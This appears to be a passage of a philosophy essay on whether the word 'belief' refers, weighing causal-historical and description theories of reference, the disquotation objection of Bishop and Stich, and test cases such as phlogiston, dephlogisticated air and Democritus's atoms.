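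Max Deutsch argues that causation solves the qua problem. When hot acid cracks a glass beaker, the heat causes the crack, not the acidity. Similarly, if Adam sees a strange animal and says "I dub this an 'elephant'", he says so because the animal is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that effects usually depend on many properties. The beaker would not have cracked if the glass had been thicker. Adam would not have spoken if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, or if he had not intended to name something. Unlike a crack, which can have several causes, "elephant" has to refer to one kind. Papic suggests that the most promising way to settle which kind is to look at the content of the speaker's intentions.

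Reinikainen offers a different causal solution, on which a word refers to the kind that explains most of the features the speaker perceived when introducing the word. Being a cat explains why the animal the speaker saw has whiskers, hunts and looks the way it does, whereas being a mammal explains far fewer of its features. So "cat" refers to cats, even if the speaker has no true description of them in mind.

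This solution avoids Papic's objection that too many properties are causally relevant, because it looks for the property that explains most of the others. But it does not help Lycan much. Reinikainen intends it for kinds that people can observe, such as cats, gold and water, and thinks that highly theoretical terms such as "electron" generally need descriptions. He says that when a theoretical term fails to refer, it is because its description was false. Lycan agrees with the eliminativist that "belief" is a theoretical term. If it is theoretical in the way that "electron" is, errors in folk psychology could leave it without a referent. Lycan could deny that it is a theoretical term, but then he would be rejecting the eliminativist's first premise and would not need the causal-historical theory to answer the argument.

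### When the samples have no kind in common

A word can also fail to refer because its samples do not form a kind. The people accused of witchcraft were real, and their accusers had plenty of causal contact with them. Reinikainen argues that "witch" still refers to nothing, because the accused were unlucky people and victims of prejudice, with nothing about them that made them a distinct kind.

He contrasts this with an example by Amie Thomasson. Ornithologists in the Florida Keys introduce the name "Key sparrow" for what they take to be a new type of bird, but every specimen is a robot that a birdwatcher has planted. Thomasson concludes that there are no Key sparrows. Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists have accidentally named a kind of robot, since the robots share a maker, a design and a function. Philosophers who accept the same facts can therefore still disagree about whether a name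 introduced by mistake refers.

There are at least three possibilities for "belief". The states people have been responding to might form one kind, in which case the word refers to that kind. They might have nothing important in common, in which case "belief" could refer to nothing, like "witch". Or they might fall into several kinds, with the word referring partly to each or to none in particular. Hensel thinks this last situation is typical of terms in psychology and similar sciences. He notes that even chemists have no single concept of acid, and that biologists use more than twenty concepts of species.

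Recent work on belief shows how hard it can be to tell these possibilities apart. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, whose theory Hensel discusses, suggest that a person can store the information that Marty loves cheesecake in one part of the mind and that Marty hates it in another. On their view, both are beliefs, and each may guide different actions. Jenson argues that a useful scientific notion of belief requires the same representation to guide both what people say and what they do, and a person's beliefs to be largely consistent. Since he doubts that any inner states meet both requirements, he concludes that cognitive science should probably give up the notion. On the causal-historical theory, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can reply that these requirements come from a false theory of belief.

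Hensel objects that defenders of belief can make this reply too easily. Whenever someone shows that nothing has a feature that beliefs are supposed to have, they can say that people were wrong about the feature. Each time they do, the claim that there are beliefs becomes less informative. Paul Churchland has always thought that brains represent the world, so if any representation can be a belief, even he accepts that there are beliefs. Hensel recommends that defenders of belief say how their account relates to the laws of folk psychology. This is a reasonable request, but it does not show that Lycan is wrong, since a claim can be true even if it is not very informative.

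It also matters how strict the standard for a natural kind is. On the strict account that Hensel describes, a natural kind has sharp boundaries, properties that lower-level kinds explain, and a place in a single hierarchy of kinds. Hensel doubts that science has found any kinds like this, since even water has blurred boundaries. Looser accounts require only that some properties occur together and cause others. Belief could meet that standard, but Hensel argues that this would not show that the kind is independent of human interests.

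However, beliefs may exist without being a natural kind, just as weeds do. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko holds that beliefs exist, because the conditions for applying the word are superficial and easy to meet, but that beliefs are not a natural enough kind to count as real. If he is right, Lycan was wrong to think that "belief" points towards a natural kind, though right that there are beliefs.

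### How the reference of a word can change

The first samples alone do not settle what a word refers to, as Gareth Evans showed in 1973 with the name "Madagascar". The name originally referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard from sailors and used it for an island. He meant to use it as they did, so the chain was unbroken, but the name now refers to the island. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) traces the name's history and places the decisive change in the sixteenth century.

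Michaelson tells a simplified version of what happened next. Because of Polo's book, mapmakers drew a large island off the coast of Africa and labelled it "Madagascar". In about 1500, storms blew the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias off course, and he came across a large island in roughly the right place. He and his crew took it for the one on their maps and called it "Madagascar". In fact, the crew named it Saint Lawrence, and the island came to be called "Madagascar" later.

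Devitt explains such changes by multiple groundings. People ground a name again each time they use it for something they are perceiving. The sailors who called the island "Madagascar" were grounding the name in the island, and after enough of these groundings its reference changed. The reference was indeterminate for a period in between. Michaelson objects that Devitt's account requires some way of weighing new uses against old ones. The description theory faces the same kind of problem in weighing the assumptions of folk psychology.

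Michaelson proposes instead that later events can settle whether an earlier use of a name was a mistake or the start of a new practice. He compares this to Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies", which became the first scat singing because of the music that followed. Similarly, Dias's use of "Madagascar" started a new practice because other people went on using the name for the island. If nobody had, his use would have been just a mistake.

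"Belief" could change its reference in the same way. Psychologists might discover an inner state that has little to do with what ordinary speakers were responding to, but call it "belief" because it plays a similar role in their theory. After decades of research and teaching, the word might come to refer to that state. People could then truly say that there are beliefs, even if an eliminativist who denied it in 1990 was right in the sense the word had then. During the change, there might be no definite answer to whether there are beliefs.

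If a mature psychology still uses the word "belief", that alone will not prove Lycan's prediction right, because the prediction requires psychologists to discover the kind to which the word already refers. Hensel notes that an eliminativist could see Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory as a sign that psychology is moving beyond folk psychology, as Churchland predicted, even though the theory still uses the word "belief".

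### Hybrid theories and other alternatives

Many philosophers have responded to the qua problem by combining the two main theories. On a hybrid theory, a speaker must be in causal contact with a sample and have a true description of what sort of thing it is. Someone who introduces "cat" might need to think of cats as a species of animal, but not to know what distinguishes them from other species.

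On a hybrid theory, whether "belief" refers depends on the description the theory requires. The word probably refers if people only need to think of beliefs as inner states that carry information and guide action, but it may not if they need to think of them as separate causes. The eliminativist and Lycan would still disagree about which assumptions matter, but they would have fewer assumptions to argue about.

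Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher propose a more specific version. Speakers notice that the samples share several properties, and they guess that some inner structure helps cause all these properties. If they are right, the word refers to everything with that structure. For "belief", the guess might be that a single kind of inner state helps produce what people sincerely say, what they infer and how they act. If these turned out to have quite different causes, the guess would be wrong and the word might not refer.

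Hybrid theories allow for less error than the original theory. If the reference of "cat" depends on the description "animal", discovering that the things we call cats are demons would show that there are no cats, which is the conclusion Kripke wanted to avoid. Reinikainen also asks how the words in the description got their reference. Children learn "dog" before "animal", so they probably do not need the more general word first.

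Causal descriptivists combine the theories differently, by building the causal-historical account into the description itself (*The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, 2023). "Belief" might then mean something like "the kind of state that our use of 'belief' comes from". This is formally a description theory, but it would give Lycan much the same result as the causal-historical theory.

Evans preferred an account on which a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that people associate with it (Yang 2017, *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*). This accounts for "Madagascar", since most of what people now associate with the name comes from the island. If the idea also applies to general terms, "belief" refers to the main source of what people think they know about beliefs. That could be an inner state that shows in speech and action. But if most of the information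 comes from a mistaken theory that each generation teaches the next, there may be no such state. Yang argues that Evans's account also faces the qua problem and sometimes picks out the wrong source, and thinks that Devitt's multiple groundings work better.

According to teleological theories, a word refers, roughly, to whatever it has to correspond to in order to do the job that has kept it in use. People presumably keep using "belief" because it helps them predict and influence one another. If it does this by tracking some state, it refers to that state, even if folk psychology describes the state badly. But the word might be useful for another reason, such as that talking about beliefs encourages people to behave consistently. *How We Make Our Ideas Clear* warns that nobody can know before investigating that an attempt to refer to something in the world has succeeded. So a teleological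 theorist would have to find out why "belief" is useful in order to know whether it refers.

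## Whether conclusions about reference settle what exists

Each theory of reference gives its own account of what "belief" refers to. Stich came to think that even the right theory would not settle whether there are beliefs, though so far it has seemed that it would. He reached this view through an argument he soon gave up, but the reason it fails helps to explain the objection he kept.

### The argument from idiosyncrasy

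In his 1991 paper, Stich said he thought causal-historical theories were the best available theories of reference, but he found no substantive property that all their causal chains share. One chain links his use of "Rebecca" to his daughter, another links "water" to water, and another links "quark" to quarks. The chains differ even in how they begin, since parents can see the baby they are naming but physicists could not see quarks. Stich thought the chains belong together only because common-sense intuition counts them all as ways of fixing what a word refers to.

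If so, there are many other ways of pairing words with things that are no more miscellaneous than the one we use. Stich called them REFERENCE\*, REFERENCE\*\* and so on. Some differ only slightly from reference, and others pair many words with quite different things. The predicate "is a belief" might refer to nothing and still REFER\* to a great many states. The only obvious objection to REFERENCE\* is that common sense does not happen to favour it. Stich therefore thought it would be "profoundly uninteresting" if "belief" referred to nothing.

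In *Deconstructing the Mind*, he spelled out what this would imply for beliefs themselves. If it is unimportant that the word refers to nothing, then it is also unimportant that there are no beliefs. Cohnitz suggests that Stich may have meant to combine this with his other worry, that folk semantics may give no answer for words in badly false theories. The result is a dilemma:

1. Only folk semantics could settle whether "is a belief" refers to anything.
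2. If folk semantics does not settle this, there is no fact about whether beliefs exist.
3. If folk semantics does settle it, the answer depends on a historical accident, so it is uninteresting whether beliefs exist.
4. Either way, there is no point in arguing about whether beliefs exist.

### Why the argument proves too much

The philosophers John Searle and Christopher Gauker convinced Stich that something was wrong with this reasoning. It is not specific to beliefs. If we replace "belief" with "black hole" throughout, it implies that arguing about whether black holes exist is pointless. But whether they exist is an important question in physics, and physicists do not answer it by studying what people take words to refer to. Stich also credits Jackson with persuading him that the same problem would arise for the big bang, Venus and cures for AIDS.

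Stich argued that taking the theory of reference from science instead of from folk semantics would not help, because physicists would then have to wait for a result in linguistics before they could say whether there are black holes. If linguists and cognitive psychologists ended up with different accounts of reference, the physicists would get conflicting answers.

Cohnitz points out that the black-hole case shows that the argument fails, but not where. One weak point is the move from what a word's reference depends on to what a thing's existence depends on. Suppose English speakers had happened to use "black hole" for unicorns. The words would then refer to nothing, but stars would still have collapsed into black holes. So even granting that black holes exist if and only if "black hole", as we use it, refers to something, it does not follow that their existence depends on how we use words.

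The same is true of beliefs. Stich may still be right that it matters little whether the word "belief" refers to anything, if reference is just the relation that common sense happens to favour. But that conclusion is about a word, and drawing one about beliefs takes a further step. He and Bishop then examined that step more closely.

### Two arguments with one step in common

Bishop and Stich divide arguments from reference into three stages. First, a philosopher adopts a substantive theory of reference, meaning one on which reference is some complex relation between words and things, such as the description theory or the causal-historical theory. The philosopher then uses the theory to conclude that a particular term does or does not refer. Finally, the philosopher draws a conclusion about something other than reference, such as what exists.

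Philosophers argue this way about many subjects. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009) describe a parallel dispute about race. Some philosophers deny that races exist because nothing fits what ordinary people believe about them. Robin Andreasen replies that, on a causal-historical theory of reference, "race" could refer to something even if ordinary people describe it wrongly.

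The table sets out the eliminativist's argument and Lycan's in the same way. Both sides accept, at least for the sake of argument, that "belief" is a theoretical term of folk psychology and that folk psychology is badly wrong.

| Stage | The eliminativist | Lycan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Theory of reference | A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties that the theory describes. The central terms of a badly false theory therefore refer to nothing. | A theoretical term refers to the kind of thing that its use traces back to in the right way, even if the theory is badly false. |
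| 2. Conclusion about the word | "Is a belief" refers to nothing. | "Is a belief" refers to inner states of a certain kind. |
| **3. Shared step** | **Something is a belief if and only if "is a belief" refers to it.** | **Something is a belief if and only if "is a belief" refers to it.** |
| Conclusion about what exists | There are no beliefs. | There are beliefs. |

The shared step is an instance of the disquotation principle:

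x is an F if and only if "is an F" refers to x

For example, something is a pig if and only if "is a pig" refers to it. The principle is so named because it lets us remove the quotation marks and move from a claim about a word to a claim about things.

Each side needs only half of the principle. The eliminativist needs the half that goes from existence to reference, which says that if there were any beliefs, "is a belief" would refer to them. The eliminativist then argues that since "is a belief" refers to nothing, there are no beliefs. Lycan needs the half that goes from reference to existence, which says that if "is a belief" refers to a certain state, that state is a belief.

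Few philosophers have written out an argument of this form in full. Cohnitz notes that critics usually reconstruct it by asking what must be added to someone's stated premises to reach the conclusion. Even Stich is an uncertain example. He later described his own case for eliminativism as an argument from reference that relied on Lewis. But Cohnitz checked the passage quoting Lewis in Stich's 1983 book and found that Stich was explaining a view about how people ascribe beliefs, which he went on to criticise, rather than using Lewis to support eliminativism.

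### The disquotation objection

Bishop and Stich accept the disquotation principle and find it hard to think of a more obvious claim about reference. They agree that no relation could be reference unless it satisfied the principle, but they object that neither the eliminativist nor Lycan has shown that the relation each favours satisfies it.

To see the difference, let R be any relation between words and things. The arguments in the table need the following to be true:

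x is an F if and only if "is an F" stands in relation R to x

This is false for many relations. Suppose a word stands in relation R to whatever has that word painted on it. Some pub signs have the word "pig" painted on them but are not pigs, and most pigs have nothing painted on them.

Nobody would confuse this relation with reference. But the relations in the two main theories also differ from each other, so at most one of them can satisfy the principle. Suppose that psychologists discover an inner state, S, which people have been responding to all along when they talk about beliefs, but which has few of the features that folk psychology attributes to beliefs. The word "belief" then stands in the causal-historical relation to S but not in the descriptive relation. So S is a belief if the causal-historical relation satisfies the principle, but not if the descriptive relation does. Perhaps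 neither relation satisfies it, for example because beliefs are public commitments and people have been responding to something else.

Calling one of the relations "reference" does not help. Bishop and Stich ask whether the disquotation principle is part of what makes a relation reference. If it is, nobody is entitled to say that the causal-historical relation is reference without a reason to think that it satisfies the principle. If it is not, Lycan may call the relation reference, but he needs a separate argument before he can use the principle. Lycan needs the same argument in either case, and so does the eliminativist.

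Kitcher suggested a defence to Bishop and Stich. Scientists often infer that something exists and then draw further conclusions about it. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there was another planet, and then worked out where it would be and how bright it would look. Johann Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846, the evening of the day he received Urbain Le Verrier's prediction. Perhaps philosophers can likewise infer from how people use a word that it refers, and then draw conclusions about what exists. Bishop and Stich answer that the astronomers relied on extremely well-confirmed theories, including Newtonian physics, at both steps. No comparable theory supports the claim that the relation described by Lycan or the eliminativist satisfies the disquotation principle.

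They would accept any cogent argument, even if its evidence were weaker than the astronomers', and they admit they cannot prove that no such argument exists. But they have no idea how one would begin, and they know of nobody who has tried to give one. In his 2009 replies, Stich extends the complaint to other sources of a theory of reference. He says that even if linguists needed a relation between words and things and called it "reference", this would be no obvious reason to think that it satisfies the principle.

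In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Stich, Mallon and two colleagues take the step from reference to existence for granted. Cohnitz, who had seen a draft, saw their readiness to do so as a sign that the earlier objection to that step was hopeless. But they do not withdraw the objection. They say in a note that arguments from reference would fail for other reasons even if someone answered it. Stich defended the objection again in his replies to critics, published the same year.

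### Why a deflationary view does not help either side

On a deflationary view of reference, the disquotation principle needs no defence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that the instances of a schema like the disquotation principle capture all there is to notions such as reference. On this view, someone who knows that "is a pig" refers to pigs, that "is a sheep" refers to sheep, and so on for every other predicate, knows everything there is to know about reference in general. Hartry Field and Paul Horwich are its best-known defenders, and Stich said in 2009 that he was inclined to agree with them.

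On the deflationary view, "refers" is useful because it lets people talk about many words at once. Someone might say that at least one technical term in an old medical book refers to nothing, without knowing which. Without a word like "refers", they would have to say that either there are no humours, or there are no vital spirits, or there are no animal magnetic fluids, and so on for every technical term in the book. Using "refers" in this way doesn't require a theory about how words connect to the world.

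Deflationists need no further argument for the disquotation principle because they think it gives the meaning of "refers." They also do not identify reference with any other relation, so they have no such relation to test against the principle.

However, deflationists cannot use the principle to argue for or against beliefs. The only general fact about reference available to them is that "is a belief" refers to a state S if and only if S is a belief. So to show that "is a belief" refers to S, they would first have to show that S is a belief, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Likewise, to show that "is a belief" refers to nothing, they would first have to show that there are no beliefs.

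This does not make eliminativism false. A deflationist can be an eliminativist, but has to argue about beliefs directly rather than from a theory of reference. The deflationary view also leaves open what would make S a belief. Two deflationists could agree about everything S does in the brain and still disagree about whether S is a belief.

Bishop and Stich's objection does not depend on the deflationary view. Someone who thinks reference is a substantive relation can accept the objection and try to answer it by showing that the relation satisfies the disquotation principle.

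### Cohnitz's reply

Cohnitz thinks this is easy to show. He first asks what kind of theory of reference would conflict with the principle. One example is a theory on which words can refer to things that do not exist. If "Pegasus" refers to a non-existent horse, the name refers to something even though Pegasus does not exist, which contradicts the half of the principle that Lycan needs. It is harder to find a theory that contradicts the half the eliminativist needs. Cohnitz's only example is a far-fetched response to logical paradoxes, on which there are things that no description applies to, but the phrase "things that no description applies to" does not apply to them. He doubts that anyone could make this theory coherent.

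Neither of the two main theories resembles these examples. Cohnitz argues that each implies every instance of the principle, which he writes in a slightly different form:

Fs exist if and only if "F" refers to something

On the description theory, "belief" refers if and only if something fits the descriptions that speakers associate with the word. Cohnitz holds that, on this theory, "beliefs exist" also amounts to saying that something fits those descriptions. The two sides of the principle therefore state the same condition and must be true or false together.

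The causal-historical theory gives a parallel result. On this theory, "belief" refers if and only if something is at the other end of the right kind of causal chain, and "beliefs exist" means that something is there. He thinks the principle seems to fail only when someone interprets its two sides using different theories. He makes the same complaint about Bishop's later argument from discarded scientific posits.

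If Cohnitz is right, any reason to accept a theory of reference is also a reason to accept the disquotation principle for the relation it describes. The arguments in the table are then valid as they stand. Since their conclusions contradict each other, at most one has true premises, and we have to find out which theory of reference is correct. Stich was in the same position before he raised the objection.

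### Does "beliefs exist" mean what Cohnitz needs it to mean?

Cohnitz's derivation relies on his account of the left-hand side, "beliefs exist", which is hard to accept if taken literally as an account of meaning. People who say that sheep exist do not seem to be talking about the word "sheep", or about causal chains leading to it. They can also say that there were sheep before anyone had a word for them, when there were no such chains. A defender could reply that those sheep were the same kind of animal as the ones our present uses trace back to. But then the causal chain helps identify which animals we mean without being part of what we say about them.

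A further difficulty is that the two sides would not contradict each other if each read its conclusion in its own way. The eliminativist's "there are no beliefs" would mean that nothing fits the descriptions people associate with "belief", while Lycan's "there are beliefs" would mean that people's use of the word traces back to something. State S in the earlier example makes both claims true. For the two sides to disagree, they must share a single meaning of "beliefs exist", and at least one of them must be wrong about what it takes for that sentence to be true.

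Lewis's version of the description theory avoids the worry about talking about words, because his definition of belief concerns what beliefs do and does not mention the word "belief". If the definition is correct, the descriptive relation does satisfy the disquotation principle in this case, as Cohnitz says. But the eliminativist then no longer needs to mention reference:

1. To be a belief is to come near enough to filling the role that folk psychology describes.
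2. Nothing comes near enough.
3. So there are no beliefs.

Lycan could rewrite his argument in a similar way:

1. To be a belief is to be a state of the same kind as those people have been responding to when they talk about beliefs.
2. There are states of that kind.
3. So there are beliefs.

Both arguments are valid without the disquotation principle. The disagreement is now about their first premises, which differ on what it takes to be a belief. Bishop and Stich are right that nobody can establish either premise just by describing a relation and calling it reference. But their objection doesn't show which premise is true, or that it doesn't matter which is. Before we can say whether S is a belief, we need to know what would make it one, and how people use "belief" is an obvious place to look.

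How people use the word "belief" affects what they claim when they say that there are beliefs, but not whether S exists or what S does. Stich claims that eliminativism has no interesting connection with the theory of reference. This is plausible if he means only that facts about words do not create or destroy mental states. It is less plausible if he means that we can decide whether "there are no beliefs" is true without considering what the sentence means.

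### A test that every theory passes

Even setting these questions about meaning aside, Cohnitz's derivation is too easy to be good evidence for a theory. Someone could propose a "paint theory", on which "sheep" refers to whatever has "sheep" painted on it. Following Cohnitz's method, they could add that "sheep exist" amounts to the claim that something has "sheep" painted on it. The two sides of each instance of the disquotation principle would then state the same condition, so the paint theory would also imply those instances.

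The paint theory is obviously wrong, because most sheep have nothing painted on them. To see this, we have to use "sheep" in its ordinary sense and compare sheep with the objects that the theory picks out. Bishop and Stich want this kind of check. They are asking whether a relation pairs "is a sheep" with sheep, and giving "sheep" a new meaning that guarantees that it does would not answer their question.

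Cohnitz touches on this difference in a footnote. He agrees that it is difficult to give a non-circular definition of "applies to" that meets a strict logical standard. But he says it is easy to show that a theory implies the disquotation principle, because we may apply the theory to our own language, including the language in which we state the principle. However, whether the theory is true of our own language is part of the dispute.

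He could reply that nobody has any reason to believe the paint theory, whereas philosophers have given many reasons for the two main theories. He claims only that whatever supports a theory also supports the principle, which is correct as a point of logic. Suppose we had established that reference is the causal-historical relation. Everyone agrees that reference satisfies the disquotation principle, so the causal-historical relation would satisfy it too, and we would not have to check each word separately. Similarly, if chemists know that water puts out fires and have established that water is H2O, they do not need a separate experiment to show that H2O puts out fires.

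So the objection shows that the first stage of an argument from reference needs evidence for what a theory of reference implies about words like "belief", and not just about words on which all the serious theories agree. It does not show that such arguments are invalid.

Cohnitz suggests getting that evidence by testing theories of reference on the many words for which we already know whether the things exist. We could then trust the theory that does best and apply it to disputed cases. This would not beg the question against anyone, because the evidence would come from words other than "belief". He thinks two theories are unlikely to be equally good in every other respect and disagree only about "belief".

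Bishop replied to Cohnitz that such a test requires another way of finding out what exists, which must already work in most cases. Arguments from reference would then be needed only in a few hard cases, he argued, and they are not obviously the best method even there. Cohnitz answered that the hard cases may be the philosophically interesting ones. He added that because both methods work in the easy cases, it is reasonable to rely on one where the other gives no answer.

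Testing theories of reference on words like "sheep" is like calibrating a new thermometer against a trusted one. Someone who has checked the new thermometer can then use it where the trusted one does not work. But if two new thermometers both match the trusted one between 0 and 100 degrees and differ from each other at 500, the readings below 100 do not show which of them to believe at 500. Similarly, the description theory and the causal-historical theory give much the same answers for words like "sheep", because most of what people believe about sheep is true of the animals they have been calling sheep. The two theories give different answers when people's descriptions are badly wrong.

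A useful test therefore needs words from theories that turned out to be badly false, but where people still agree about what exists. "Phlogiston" and "planet" both qualify, since everyone agrees that planets exist and phlogiston does not.

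## Test cases from the history of science

A theory of reference is flawed if it implies that phlogiston exists or that planets do not. Philosophers have tested both main theories on "phlogiston", "planet" and other terms from badly mistaken science.

The table gives six cases. Its fourth column assumes Lewis's tolerant version of the description theory, on which a term can refer to something that fits its description well enough. On the strict version, none of the six terms refers to anything.

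| Term | What people believed | What turned out to be there | Referent on the description theory | Referent on the causal-historical theory | Do scientists now say it exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | Burning bodies give off this substance | Burning bodies combine with oxygen | Nothing | Nothing, or some gas involved in burning | No |
| Dephlogisticated air | Air without phlogiston, in which things burn better | Oxygen | Borderline: oxygen or nothing | Oxygen | They say that oxygen exists and have dropped the old term |
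| Caloric | A fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones | The energy of moving molecules | Nothing | Nothing, or molecular motion | No |
| Witches | People who cause calamities by magic | Innocent people, and calamities with other causes | Nobody | Nobody, if the accused did not form a kind | No |
| Democritus's atoms | Tiny, indivisible particles that make up all matter | Tiny particles that make up ordinary matter but have parts | Atoms, if being indivisible is not essential | Atoms, if his use of the word traces back to them | Yes, but not as indivisible |
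| Mendel's genes | Paired factors that parents pass on and that account for inherited traits | Stretches of DNA that affect traits in complicated ways | Genes, if the fit is close enough | The DNA behind the patterns he saw in peas | Yes |

Democritus wrote in Greek, and biologists introduced the word "gene" only after Mendel's death. So the question in these cases is whether the words Democritus and Mendel used referred to what we now call atoms and genes.

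### Phlogiston and the causal-historical theory

Ramsey and colleagues ask why scientists did not conclude that phlogiston is oxygen and caloric is kinetic energy, and that the earlier theories had just been wrong about some of their properties. The question is awkward for Lycan, who is willing to say that people can be wrong in much of what they believe about almost anything and still be talking about it. Chemists could likewise have said that phlogiston is oxygen, and so exists, and that their predecessors were wrong to think that burning bodies give it off. If such a reinterpretation is enough to show that what a discarded theory described exists, it is hard to see how scientists could ever show that something does not exist.

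However, the causal-historical theory does not imply that every theoretical term refers. Cohnitz imagines an astronomer who posits an undiscovered star to explain some puzzling data, when there is no star and the measurements were faulty. It would be absurd to say that the astronomer's word refers to the measuring error. In a similar real case, Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune, later posited a planet called Vulcan to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. There is no such planet, and Einstein explained the orbit without one.

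Phlogiston is a harder case because oxygen took part in the fires that the phlogiston chemists watched, though other things did too. Papineau takes the unwanted referent to be air that has lost its oxygen, while some chemists in the 1780s identified phlogiston with hydrogen. Causal contact alone does not determine which of these candidates the word refers to, or rule them all out. The natural way to rule them out is to say that chemists used the word for a substance that all burning bodies give off. Burning bodies take oxygen in, and there is no one substance that they all give off, so the word refers to nothing.

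This answer turns the causal-historical theory into a hybrid theory, so Lycan could use it only if he also said which description goes with "belief".

### Atoms and the strict description theory

The strict description theory has the opposite problem. Democritus's word "atomos" means "uncuttable", but atoms have nuclei and electrons, and physicists can split them. On the strict theory, he was therefore not talking about atoms, and neither were the nineteenth-century chemists who thought atoms were indivisible.

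McDowell (2025) notes that philosophers usually attribute a related view to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. On this view, a term's meaning consists entirely of its definition and its connections to other terms, so scientists who change the definition are no longer talking about the same thing. Cohnitz objects that scientists with different theories could then never disagree, because at least one side would not be talking about anything. They also could not make gradual progress, because a false theory could not be partly right about its subject.

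He also imagines an eccentric scientist who, working alone, develops a hopelessly false theory of what he calls "quarks". This does not show that there are no quarks, because physicists have a better theory of them. Similarly, the eliminativist needs to show both that one theory of belief is badly false and that it is unlikely that any true theory of the mind will include beliefs.

The tolerant description theory allows that Democritus's atoms exist, since something fits most of what he believed about them. But what fits best depends on which of his assumptions mattered most. The atoms of the chemical elements fit his idea that different kinds of matter contain different kinds of atom. Electrons and quarks fit his idea of indivisibility better, since as far as physicists know they have no parts.

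These cases count against the strict description theory, and against any causal theory on which every theoretical term refers. They give us much less reason to choose between the moderate versions, which mostly agree about the six terms. The moderate versions disagree most clearly about "dephlogisticated air", but philosophers also disagree about whether dephlogisticated air exists.

### Kitcher's account of "dephlogisticated air"

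The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed his account of this term to defend scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. Larry Laudan had challenged realism with a list of once-successful theories whose central terms, we now believe, referred to nothing. His list includes the phlogiston theory, the caloric theory and the theory that four bodily fluids control health. If so many successful theories were wrong about what exists, today's may be wrong too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

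Part of Kitcher's answer, as Bishop and Stich describe it, is that the same word can refer in different ways on different occasions. He distinguishes three cases:

- The speaker mainly intends to pick out whatever fits a description.
- The speaker mainly intends to pick out something that is present.
- The speaker intends to use the word as other people do, or as they themselves did before. The referent then depends on an earlier use of one of the other two kinds.

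Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, produced oxygen and called it "dephlogisticated air". Sometimes he used the term for whatever remains when phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly give off, is removed from air. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so the term then referred to nothing. At other times he used it for the gas that he and his mice had breathed in an experiment, and then it referred to oxygen. His claim that things burn better in this gas than in ordinary air was therefore true. Kitcher describes such claims as "true doctrines trying to escape from flawed language".

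Bishop and Stich reply that Kitcher has not shown that the relation he describes makes Priestley's statement true. They accept that a statement is true if its subject term refers to a thing that has the stated property. But they say Kitcher needs an argument that his relation satisfies this principle, just as Lycan needs an argument for the disquotation principle.

If Kitcher's account also applies to "belief", one person's use of the word may refer when another's does not. Suppose a psychologist uses "belief" for whatever state led a particular person to take an umbrella, and a philosopher uses it for whatever fits the description "separately stored cause of action". If the mind stores nothing separately, the philosopher's use refers to nothing, but the psychologist's may still refer to some state. Most people probably use the word as others do, so what they refer to would depend on earlier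 uses that nobody has a record of.

### Bishop's dilemma

In *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, Bishop (2003) objects to this whole way of defending realism. He distinguishes two senses of "refer". In one, "phlogiston" refers if and only if phlogiston exists. In the other, a word refers if it stands in the relation to something that some substantive theory of reference describes, such as being linked to it by the right kind of causal chain.

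Bishop uses an example to show that a word can refer in the substantive sense but not in the other. Someone believes that conscious beings called Gremlins are responsible both for light and for the production of beer in Ecuador. They point at a window and say to a friend, "Please draw the shade, the Gremlins are hurting my eyes." "Gremlins" can reasonably be taken to refer to light here in the substantive sense, since this explains what the speaker wants. But there are no Gremlins, so in the other sense the word refers to nothing.

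Now suppose that a realist's theory implies that "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen. Bishop argues that the realist has two options:

1. The realist can accept that if a term refers, the thing exists. But then dephlogisticated air exists, and so do the light waves that nineteenth-century physicists thought travelled through the ether. Bishop calls this collection of discarded things the metaphysical zoo.
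2. The realist can reject the step from reference to existence. But then the theory of reference does not help to show that the things in successful theories exist, which is what the dispute was about.

Bishop thinks the first option makes nonsense of the history of science. Scientists have given detailed evidence that these things do not exist, and the realist would have to tell them that they misunderstand the words. Physicists who argued over whether light consists of waves or particles would have been positing the same thing all along. He adds that a realist who takes this option could say that our theories are true, but not that we understand them.

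### Cohnitz's replies

Cohnitz thinks the realist can safely take the first option and accept that dephlogisticated air exists, since this means only that oxygen exists, which nobody denies. The realist doesn't have to accept most of the really embarrassing entities, such as witches and phlogiston, because the words for them are not natural-kind terms and do not refer. Cohnitz also thinks the dispute about light still has a point, because both sides were talking about light and disagreed about its nature. To the charge that we would not understand our own theories, he replies that if the theories are true, so are our beliefs about the things in them, which leaves little for us to be ignorant of.

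He is right about the dispute over light. People could point to light without settling what it consisted of, so both sides were talking about the same thing. His reply about dephlogisticated air also works, provided that the realist distinguishes Priestley's two uses of the term. Priestley used it both for the gas in his experiment, which exists, and for air with its phlogiston removed, which does not. Chemists who deny that dephlogisticated air exists need not be misunderstanding the term, because they are using it in the second, descriptive way.

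The reply about phlogiston is weaker. The chemists who used the word did think it named a kind of substance, and they had plenty of contact with real kinds of gas. Saying that "phlogiston" is not a natural-kind term because it refers to no kind does not explain why none of these gases is its referent. The description "what burning bodies give off" explains this, but a purely causal theory of reference cannot use that description.

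Cohnitz also points out that the dilemma is not a problem for Lycan, who accepts that beliefs exist. But Priestley's case suggests that Lycan might gain little from this. If "belief" refers to an inner state that fits folk psychology as badly as oxygen fits the description "air without phlogiston", then Lycan is right that beliefs exist, but the eliminativist is also right that nothing is the way people thought beliefs were.

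### Which case "belief" resembles

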